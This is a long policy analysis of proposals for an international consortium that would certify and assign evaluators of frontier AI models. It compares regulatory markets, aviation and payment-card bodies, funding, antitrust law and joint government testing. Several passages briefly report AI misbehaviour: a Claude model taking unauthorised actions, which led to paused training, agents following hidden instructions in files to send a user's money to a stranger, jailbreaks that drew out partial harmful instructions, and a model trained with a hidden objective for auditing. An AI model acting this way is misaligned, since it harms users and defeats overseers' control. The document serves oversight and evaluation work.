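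Anthropic has since abandoned most of the system that the consortium planned to borrow. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped using the levels to classify models and applied them only to sets of safeguards, and that in March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level in advance. It now uses the levels only to describe protections for existing models.

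Evaluators could not have tested Heron for signs of level 3 unless that level had been defined in advance. The consortium could define its own levels, but Anthropic gave up doing so because dangerous abilities do not emerge together, and the consortium would face the same problem. A model may be excellent at biology and poor at cyberattacks, so a single level would describe it badly. The consortium would do better to set a separate threshold for each danger, which would also suit its plan to certify evaluators for particular types of risk.

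Anthropic also stopped relying on tests written in advance, because they may miss new dangers. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, and that third parties decide which developers must do this and whether their arguments are adequate. The consortium's job would be similar to that of these third parties. Until such a system exists, Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewers, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

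Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy also support a coordinated response. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay its most capable models until its safety measures match its competitors', but only if it has strong evidence that all those competitors can show their own models are safe. It expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. A consortium that tested every frontier model could provide that information.

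### Keeping the evaluators strict

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors suggest several ways to prevent lax testing. The most important is for the consortium, not the developer, to choose who evaluates each frontier model. It would assign several evaluators according to their strengths, because no single organisation could test for everything reliably. If two evaluators each have an independent 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability, there is an 84% chance that at least one will find it. The gain is smaller if they use the same methods, so the consortium would need evaluators with different approaches.

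The proposal presents assigning evaluators to developers only as a possibility. It also considers letting developers hire any accredited evaluator, which would be easier to set up but would bring back much of the incentive to choose a lax one.

If the consortium assigned evaluators, it would also have to set their fees, since a developer could not go elsewhere if the price was too high. It could then set higher fees for work on neglected risks, for example by raising the price of testing for long-term planning if too many evaluators specialised in deception. Fixed fees would do little good without assignment, because developers choosing among evaluators that charged the same price would have even more reason to pick lenient ones.

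This plan could break antitrust law, which usually bars competitors from agreeing on prices. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors note that American antitrust law also covers non-profit organisations and suggest that the government might make an exception. They say either regulators or developers could impose the prices. Regulators would be the better choice, because developers could set fees too low to pay for thorough evaluations.

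The consortium would also limit the number of certificates for each type of risk. It might start with biological risks, cyber risks and ethical concerns, and add others later. Evaluators normally compete for customers, which rewards them for being easy to please. If certificates were limited, evaluators would also compete to impress the expert panels that award them, which could reward better research. The panels would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

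For this to work, the panels have to recognise a good evaluator. The consortium's proposers doubt that any accreditation process could ensure that all evaluators were really trying to find unexpected dangers. A panel could partly check evaluators by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. Anthropic researchers did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective. But an evaluator who can find a planted objective may still miss an ability that nobody knows about.

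Limiting certificates also works against the proposal's goal of a greater variety of evaluators. There might be too few evaluators to test all the frontier models, in which case the consortium would look for academics to help. It might also hesitate to punish a bad evaluator if hardly anyone else could do the work. The accounting industry has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four firms to audit most of the world's large companies. Regulators have been wary of doing anything that might destroy another firm.

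The last safeguard is anonymity. The consortium could pass reports to developers without naming the evaluators, who could then reject a model without fear of losing future work. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors concede that this may be unrealistic. Evaluators would have to keep their specialities secret, and the people involved already know one another. With only six organisations in the field, a developer could easily have guessed who had written a report on biological weapons.

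Anonymity would also make it harder for the public to learn which evaluators had repeatedly missed dangers. If the consortium assigned all the work, anonymity would be less necessary, because a developer could not punish an evaluator by hiring someone else. Individual testers might still go easy on a company where they hoped to get a job. The consortium could require a waiting period before testers took such jobs, although this would make them harder to recruit.

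### Regulatory markets

Much of the thinking behind certification comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and later developed the idea in detail. Governments would require AI companies to buy the services of a private regulator, and would license these regulators, check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

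A regulatory market is meant to combine technical skill with democratic control. Governments struggle to write detailed rules for a technology that changes so fast. Industry bodies know more about it, but nobody elected them to decide how much bias in a hiring program is acceptable. The government would decide what results it wanted, and private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. This differs from self-regulation, in which companies set their own goals.

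Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the danger that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose testing gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists, even terrorists who used the best known ways around its safeguards. The experts would first judge for themselves what counted as high confidence, then add exact measurements as they learned more.

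Developers could choose among the licensed companies and switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expect developers to compare cost and efficiency, but not strictness, because every licensed company would have to meet the government's standard. If this worked, developers would have no incentive to choose a lax tester, and no one would have to assign evaluators to them.

Private regulation would work best where officials can measure results. If the cars overseen by one private regulator crash more often than others, the government can see that and act. But biological attacks are so rare that a lax tester of biological risks and a strict one might both go ten years without any, so officials could not grade them by counting attacks. Experts would have to judge the testers' methods instead, and wherever they judged badly, developers could again shop around for a lax tester. For frontier AI, the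 consortium's plan to assign evaluators is therefore safer.

Hadfield and Clark also point out that a market needs enough customers. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators, and losing one customer could ruin a regulator. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so evaluators of those models would be particularly vulnerable to losing a customer. An international market would help, because evaluators could work for developers in several countries.

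Hadfield and Clark also describe two cases in which governments relied on intermediaries and failed to supervise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, whose customers were often the issuers they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. The agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes. In the other case, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. Private testing reduces a government's work, but officials still need enough money and expertise to identify testers who do poor work.

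Gruetzemacher and his co-authors add another layer to the regulatory market, forming a chain:

regulator → consortium → evaluator → developer

In Heron's case, the government would make approval a legal condition of release. The consortium would certify evaluators and assign them to test the model, and the developer would have to give them access. The evaluators' findings would go back to the consortium and the government, so a discovery in one laboratory could lead to a new standard or a warning to other countries. Evaluators working separately for different customers would find it much harder to organise such a response.

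The extra layer has a drawback that the proposal does not fully address. Hadfield and Clark have the government license private regulators, but here the consortium would license them, and its members could include both developers and evaluators. The companies being tested might then help write the standards, which would bring back the lack of democratic control that regulatory markets are supposed to fix, particularly if governments accepted the standards without reviewing them. The proposal suggests that members with conflicts of interest might have no say in decisions, but it leaves this open. Governments could protect against the problem more simply by setting the required results themselves and keeping the power to cancel any certificate.

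Hadfield and Clark's plan also leaves more room for countries to differ. They think governments will rarely agree on detailed standards, so each government would license the private regulators it trusted. A facial recognition company could hire a regulator licensed by both Canada and Japan, and sell its product in both countries. This approach is sensible for issues such as privacy, where countries can tolerate one another's choices. The consortium's common standard makes more sense for catastrophic risks, because a country with lax rules would endanger other countries too.

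American lawmakers have begun to adopt outside auditing, but have generally let developers choose the auditor. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, a narrower task than finding out whether a model is dangerous. The law does include rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access to material (DLA Piper, 2026).

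California followed in September with a law on how outside organisations can assess AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. The trade publication CIO Dive describes these laws as a foundation in case audits become compulsory. The closest American plan to a regulatory market is the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan draft from members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Developers would still hire their own auditors, so the government would have to supervise the auditors closely.

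### What the consortium would borrow from other industries

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors looked at existing organisations that do parts of the consortium's job. They considered ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the best example of an organisation that brings auditors together with those they audit, because it employs the auditors who check its member countries.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) shows how an auditor can have influence without enforcement powers. In 2015 it announced a serious safety concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines. ICAO could not ground any aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and Thailand reformed its system. Governments could similarly refuse to let companies sell a model that the consortium had rejected.

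The comparison is weaker in other respects. ICAO audits governments, which then supervise their own airlines, while the consortium's evaluators would test the companies' products directly. ICAO is also backed by a treaty and has decades of knowledge about why aircraft crash. Japan could protect its airports by keeping aircraft out, but banning the sale of a dangerous AI model would not stop someone abroad from using it to attack Japanese computers.

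The consortium would need to spread news of a dangerous ability as quickly as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), its model for speed, shares information. FIRST's members are the teams that deal with cyberattacks for companies and governments, and they also use it to agree on standards.

However, a software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch, after which publishing the details does little harm. AI developers, by contrast, may have no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model. Details of how an evaluator found the ability could also help a criminal use it or a competitor build a more capable model. The consortium would therefore have to share less information than FIRST's members do, or share it with fewer people. It would also have to get companies to pause, while FIRST has no power to make its members do anything.

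The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded in 2006, sets rules for protecting card data. The card companies enforce these rules through their contracts and can fine those that break them. The council also qualifies outside assessors, who check whether large shops and payment companies follow the rules. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors value the council because its members include both companies that follow its standards and other standard-setting bodies. They describe it as concerned with standards rather than auditing, but its role in qualifying assessors makes it more like their design than that description suggests.

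In this system, a shop generally chooses and pays its own assessor, a weakness the consortium is supposed to avoid. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, but by mid-December thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million payment cards from its systems. The theft does not prove that the assessor was lax, since a company can follow every rule and still have a weakness the rules do not cover. An AI model could likewise pass all its tests and still have a weakness they do not cover. The card companies also have a strong reason to keep their standards high, because fraud costs their industry money, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the AI industry.

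The Geosynthetic Institute is the least known of the four organisations, but it has almost all the functions the consortium would have. It deals with geotextiles, the fabrics that engineers bury in soil to drain or strengthen it. Its members include manufacturers, testing laboratories, universities and government agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers. Separate branches accredit laboratories, certify products, do research, provide training and distribute information. Under the proposal, the consortium could divide its work in the same way, with a research branch to improve tests that nobody else was working on.

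Geotextiles are far easier to test than AI. An engineer knows what a fabric is for and how strong it has to be, so a laboratory can test it by pulling a sample until it tears, but general-purpose models have no such specification. The agencies that buy the fabric also want strict tests because they have to repair the road if the fabric fails, while an AI company's customers bear little of the risk of a catastrophe.

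Like Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food, the institute also depends on governments to give its decisions force. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors note that this arrangement works well for food because a country that accepts falsely labelled products doesn't harm a country that rejects them. For AI, the consortium would need most countries to take part, including those where companies might go to avoid its tests.

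## Would developers and governments take part in a consortium of evaluators?

At first, no law would require anyone to join the evaluators' consortium. Developers, governments and evaluators would each have to decide that the benefits of membership outweighed what they gave up, and that balance would be much better for some than for others.

### What developers would gain and lose

The main attraction for a developer is a single test that everyone accepts. Suppose there are six frontier developers, six evaluators and ten governments. If each of them deals separately with everyone in the other two groups, there are 156 relationships. If each deals only with a consortium, there are 22. A developer would also hear quickly about dangerous abilities in competitors' models, and if it had to pause, it would know that its competitors had stopped too.

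In return, the developer would have to let outsiders examine its models before release, and the outsiders would learn something about its methods. It would also no longer choose its tester, so it could not drop one that was slow, incompetent or too strict.

Google DeepMind objected to outside access in 2023. Its researchers, led by Laura Weidinger, suggested that developers' own teams were best placed to evaluate what a model can do, with little outside involvement. According to *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, their argument was that unreleased systems contain new components that evaluators have to work on closely with the people who built them, which outsiders could not do. Companies that build applications would be mainly responsible for evaluating misuse, and outside groups for wider effects on society.

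Gruetzemacher and his co-authors replied that this argument "rings hollow". IAEA inspectors already examine sensitive nuclear technology, sometimes in fortified sites whose computers have no outside connection, and governments manage to accommodate them. They added that Google DeepMind's division of labour could look like an attempt to avoid liability.

The reply deals with secrecy better than with expertise. IAEA inspectors mostly check that declared nuclear material is where it should be, so they know what they are measuring. An evaluator searching an unfamiliar system for an unknown ability needs much more help from its builders. States also admit IAEA inspectors because they have signed agreements that require it, whereas a developer could refuse. Still, the need for expertise is a reason for Google DeepMind's staff to help outside evaluators rather than exclude them.

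Developers have become more willing to work with outside evaluators. By September 2026 key companies had committed to giving evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomed companies' calls to "embed" outside testers, who would work inside the company, and cited posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

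Embedded evaluators could see more than the 2023 proposal asked for. The letter's signatories want them to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The signatories ask companies to rely on independent evaluators but do not propose that anyone else choose them, so each company would still decide whom to invite. Developers now seem more willing to share confidential information than to let others choose who tests them.

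In a voluntary consortium, the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Their absence might make customers suspicious, increasingly so as more competitors joined, but this would put little pressure on them to join if customers cared mainly about what a model could do for them. A government could make the pressure much stronger by buying only from members.

### What governments and evaluators would gain and lose

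Governments would get expertise that most of them cannot afford to employ. A country with no frontier developer and a small technical staff would gain the most, because it could rely on certified evaluators instead of a foreign company's claims. Demand for such help is growing. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

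Governments of countries with frontier developers have more reason to hesitate. If an evaluator found that an American model could hack into power stations, American officials would probably want to know before anyone else, and might not want a body with foreign members to know at all. They might also refuse to let such a body delay a product they considered important to the national economy.

The United States already treats evaluation partly as a national interest. In February 2026 its AI institute committed to advocating for American interests in the international network of such institutes, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* from NIST, the US standards agency. In May NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its own AI consortium and made promoting American AI one of the consortium's tasks, according to MeriTalk's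 *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors had warned that this kind of mission would give researchers in other countries a good reason to take their expertise elsewhere. They also expected distrust between East and West to make it hard for Western countries to verify evaluations of Eastern developers.

The 2023 proposal for an international consortium of evaluators also discusses national consortia as an alternative. These would be easier to set up and could have more power to enforce their decisions, and they might later coordinate with one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a very similar design to the 2023 one, but for a single country. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to developers.

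Evaluators would gain steadier work and access to models without needing contacts at the developer. They would lose the freedom to set their own prices and, if the consortium assigned the work, to choose their customers. New evaluators without contacts would benefit most. Established evaluators that developers already invite in would gain less, and they might earn more by negotiating for themselves. This is a problem for the consortium, which would need experienced evaluators most.

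### Who would vote, and who would pay?

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors suggest giving members with a conflict of interest only a passive role, which would keep developers from voting on their own tests. But evaluators have a conflict too, because they would be voting on their own certificates and fees. If neither group could vote, governments, academics and civil society groups would be left to run a highly technical organisation.

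The proposal for an evaluators' consortium mentions CERN's arrangement as one way to divide control between governments and specialists. CERN's member states decide on budgets and general aims, while its scientists largely control daily work. Similarly, governments in an evaluators' consortium could decide which risks matter, and specialists could decide how to test for them. The difficult decisions would involve both political and technical judgment, such as how much help a model may give a would-be bomb-maker before it fails the evaluation.

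Under the proposal, the founding members would also agree on the first standards by consensus. That would give every participant a veto, including any developer that was supposed to be passive. A majority vote among members without conflicts of interest would be quicker, but developers might refuse to accept the result.

The consortium could raise money from developers, governments or both. Under the first option, developers would pay their evaluators, who would pass some of the money to the consortium as dues or licence fees. With so few frontier developers, each would provide a large share of the income and could threaten to leave. The Federation of American Scientists' plan has the same weakness because its fees would be optional. A compulsory levy would work better. American public companies, for example, have to pay for the board that oversees their auditors, so a company that dislikes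 the board cannot cut the board's budget.

Governments could pay instead, but they could also threaten to stop paying. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors therefore look again at CERN, where each state contributes according to its GDP but has only one vote. They report that larger contributors have occasionally tried to gain influence in proportion to their payments, mostly without success.

Governments would be less willing to accept CERN's formula for AI. If Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States shared the cost by GDP, the United States would pay nearly half and Kenya about 0.2%, but each would have one vote. American officials might accept that for particle physics, where experiments don't reduce American companies' sales. They would be less likely to pay half the budget of a body that could reject an American company's main product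 over their objections.

### Would competition law allow it?

The proposal mentions antitrust law only in connection with fixed fees for evaluations, for which it suggests an exemption. American courts are unlikely to create one on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it had to forbid engineers to compete on price because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The consortium would be making almost the same argument about cheap evaluations. Fees that a regulator set under a new law would be much safer from antitrust challenges than fees the members agreed among themselves.

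A coordinated pause could be a bigger legal problem, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell a product. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers would be trying to prevent harm rather than withholding a benefit from the public, but they would still be agreeing to limit technical development. A company behind its competitors could also use a safety pause to catch up.

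The risk differs between the four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett described. Developers that each pause because of public pressure have made no agreement with one another. Those that promise one another in advance to pause are probably the most exposed. Hiring the same auditor might reduce the risk if each developer signed a separate contract, though a court could still treat the auditor as a go-between for an agreement. A pause required by law carries the least risk.

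Governments can also permit cooperation that would otherwise be illegal. EU law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A short pause, limited to models with one dangerous ability, would have a reasonable chance of approval under either system. Developers would need that approval in advance, because an application could take too long in an emergency.

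### How a consortium could fail

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors warn that, among other risks, a well-intentioned consortium could become a lobbying group if developers or evaluators had too much power and used its contacts with policymakers for their own benefit. They would guard against this with a governing body of policymakers, academics and specialists in the dangers that evaluators test for. The consortium would have to compete for these people with AI companies, which can usually pay more.

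The consortium could also end up writing standards that nobody enforces. Regulators might ignore it, or countries outside the West might see it as a Western project. Its knowledge might fall so far behind the industry that its standards no longer cover the main risks. An expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would be simpler, but the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*.

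Developers might also free-ride, joining to learn from their competitors' evaluations while revealing as little as possible about their own models. The paper cites research on patent consortia that failed because companies had too little incentive to take part, and on research consortia that depended so heavily on one member that they collapsed when it left.

The consortium could make membership depend on what a developer reports. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, recorded a similar suggestion from a workshop it co-hosted in Singapore in December 2024. Regulators would reward companies that report incidents by giving them certificates or a place in a consortium of trusted providers. If regulators punished every report severely, companies would report less. Workshop participants also concluded that formal testing standards might be premature, which is an argument against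 giving a new consortium the power to set them yet.

Research suggests that international organisations often fail. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *What kills international organizations?* (2020), found that wars, economic crises and other outside shocks were a leading cause of their collapse. New organisations, those with few members and those without a strong central structure were the most vulnerable to these shocks. If the evaluators' consortium started small, as its proposers thought it might have to, it would begin with all three weaknesses.

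An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In *Life, death, or zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classed nearly 38% of the international economic organisations in her sample as "zombies" of this kind and about 10% as effectively dead. Organisations tend to become zombies when their best staff leave or when member states turn them into political tools. Both are risks for the consortium, because AI companies would try to hire its best evaluators and governments would care a great deal about its decisions. Gray's percentages are only a rough guide to the chances of a technical body, because she studied economic organisations.

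### The network of government institutes

The international body most like the proposed consortium is a network that governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The new name drops "Safety", and the members now focus on the science of measuring AI.

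The network carried out three joint tests in its first nine months.

| Published | Who led | Models | Languages | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one test | Maths, reading, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Safeguards against harmful requests |
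| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Six unnamed models, two of them as judges | 9 | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; hacking ability |

The first exercise produced the best evidence that evaluators need common methods. The three institutes gave the same model the same set of school maths problems. The United States measured 96.4% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. They compared code and found that their software extracted answers differently and let the model write for different lengths. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after a correction. On a reading test, for which the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed or failed depending on which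 government tested it.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, a model might warn the user and then give part of the harmful instructions. Native speakers had to check the answers because an AI judge missed subtle cases.

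The third exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The dataset's roughly 1,500 tasks were about 160 tasks repeated in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The institutes wrote simulated tools, so the agents could do no real damage.

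In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better agent passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the other about 35%. The highest rates in the earlier conversational tests were around 99%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the agents also failed if they refused a harmless task and, on some tasks, if they could not use the tools. AI judges disagreed with human judges 23–28% of the time and were usually more lenient, which weakens the case for automating the consortium's routine tests.

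A separate part of the third exercise tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same challenges while changing one setting at a time. They found faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so they may have underestimated what the models could do. An evaluator who missed such faults might certify a dangerous model as harmless.

These exercises show that governments can test models together, and that joint testing exposes errors one institute might miss. They provide little evidence about whether governments would share control, because no release depended on the results and the participants said the method mattered more than the scores. The United States, home to most frontier developers, took part in the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. The network has also done less joint testing recently. In January 2026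 Singapore and South Korea published their own test of whether agents leak data, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

The network has recently produced mainly guidance. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. Members also published their own views on open questions. Canada's institute, for example, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

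### An association of evaluators

Independent evaluators have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations. The non-profit Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Several evaluators have begun to use it, including Transluce and METR, the successor to ARC Evals.

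The forum's letter of September 2026 indicates what evaluators want from developers. A frontier company should not own an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings after giving the company a limited time to remove sensitive details. They should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding if their findings are unflattering.

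Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked several of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

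*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators, who may not be invited back after a harsh report.

The forum could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosure and a waiting period between jobs. But no rule about an evaluator's conduct can guarantee its future access, because the developer can still choose someone else next time. The 2023 plan for the consortium to assign evaluators would solve this, but nobody has yet put it into practice for frontier AI.

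### Has anyone met the 2023 objectives?

No existing body acts as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments, as the proposed consortium would. The government network invites companies and civil society to some meetings, and the forum brings evaluators together. Neither appears to have a system for warning every frontier developer about a dangerous ability or for arranging a joint pause. NIST's consortium includes companies and other organisations, but it serves only one country.

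There has been more progress on standards. The forum's standard covers evaluators' independence and access, while the network's guidance covers how to run a test, so the two complement each other fairly well. The network took 20 months to complete its first guidance, which is much slower than Gruetzemacher and his co-authors had in mind. Neither body can make anyone follow its advice.

The EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to test a general-purpose model, order the model's removal from the market or impose fines. In 2024, however, no official standards existed for the evaluations that the AI Act requires. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues therefore proposed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that a group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions write standards and keep revising them, because rigid standards could hold back such a young science. An international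 consortium could write the standards instead, and the EU could enforce them in Europe, if European officials were willing to rely on a body they did not control.

The objective of advising regulators covers both helping governments learn to assess risks themselves and certifying evaluators. The network largely meets the first part because its members are government bodies that train their own staff by testing together. No international body certifies evaluators of frontier AI. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would do so for the United States if Congress created it. As a smaller step, the network's members could recognise one another's certificates, but they would first have to agree on the standard an evaluator must meet to receive one.

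## Can testing make a moratorium unnecessary?

The two proposals disagree most directly about when an AI system becomes dangerous. Testers have until release to find a problem if the danger begins only when people can use the system, but a test of the finished model comes too late if the danger can begin during training. Hausenloy and colleagues call evaluation after development "insufficient" because an advanced system could improve rapidly during training. They would therefore forbid training such systems outside MAGIC.

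A system could do harm before its release if spies stole it, if its developer used it internally, or if it acted on computers it was not supposed to touch. In 2023 these were mostly predictions. By September 2026 Anthropic had paused some training because its model Claude took unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

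*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Alan Chan, who co-wrote the evaluators' paper, has warned that companies often do not apply safeguards to the models they use internally, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

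These cases count against any scheme that waits until a model's release to test it. They count less against the evaluators' consortium, which would test frontier models throughout training. MAGIC would also depend on tests during training, because its staff would have to recognise a dangerous ability before they could abort a run.

How well this works depends on how often evaluators test. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, and evaluators test the model every ten days and need five days to analyse the results. If a dangerous ability appears just after a test, 15 days could pass before anyone knows. Pausing training during each analysis would keep the model from improving until the results were known, but would make the run about 50% longer. A company racing its competitors would resist that delay more than MAGIC would.

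### What testing offers without a ban

Testing can start without a treaty, since one government and a few willing companies are enough. It can also lead to a pause that affects only models with a dangerous ability, while a ban stops harmless large models too. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2023 survey in which governance experts, asked about 50 possible policies, gave the highest priority to assessing risks before deployment and evaluating models for dangerous abilities. This shows broad support for testing, but many of the experts may have thought testing alone was not enough.

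The United States has since held back a release for testing. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *AISN #77* (2026), officials had OpenAI limit early access to GPT-5.6 so they would have time to assess the model's abilities, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. No other country had to agree to this, but OpenAI had already built the model, so the assessment could not have prevented any harm during training.

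A moratorium also depends on testing. Compute measures the size of a training run, but someone has to test the resulting model to learn what it can do. Miotti and Wasil relied partly on GPT-4's exam results when they chose the moratorium threshold. As training methods improve, MAGIC would need similar evidence to decide how far to lower the threshold.

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors support testing but do not expect it to work entirely by itself, because their consortium could not reach everyone. The consortium could evaluate an open-source project that cooperated, but they knew of few ways to monitor projects that regulators do not normally watch. Rogue states might also train models in secret. They say that controls on computing power could help with both problems, though governments would first have to build the infrastructure and agree to cooperate.

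### The five objections to companies' own policies

Miotti and Wasil direct their criticism of testing at responsible scaling policies. They raise five objections: the policies treat a model as safe until auditors show otherwise, nobody can enforce them, the necessary safeguards do not exist, a company need not say how it will respond to a dangerous finding, and the tests are incomplete. They consider it self-defeating to presume safety when the risk is human extinction, because the first clear evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself.

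They point out that Anthropic admitted in its first policy that it did not yet know how to protect people from systems at its level 4, which they equate with AGI. They also doubt that anyone could list every dangerous situation to test for, since people keep discovering new things models can do long after millions of people have started using them.

The objection about companies' responses is now the weakest. Bengio and colleagues compare the policies that companies had published by 2025, and most of them state a response:

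| Developer | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability, which could open new routes to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards and security are strong enough |
| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Meta | "High" risk | Do not release the model |
| Amazon | Ability that could cause significant public harm if misused | Do not release the model without suitable safeguards |
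| Microsoft | "High" or "critical" risk | Carry out further review and add safeguards |
| Naver | "High" risk | Do not deploy the system |

In these examples, only OpenAI and Meta would stop development. The other responses affect release or add safeguards, so they would do little about a model that is dangerous during training.

The record is mixed on the presumption of safety. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Acting without proof of danger is closer to what Miotti and Wasil wanted. But the companies still released the models, and adding a safeguard costs a company much less than giving up a product.

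Anthropic's experience shows why a clear limit is hard to apply. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a level, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so those tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed the level. The company added safeguards as a precaution.

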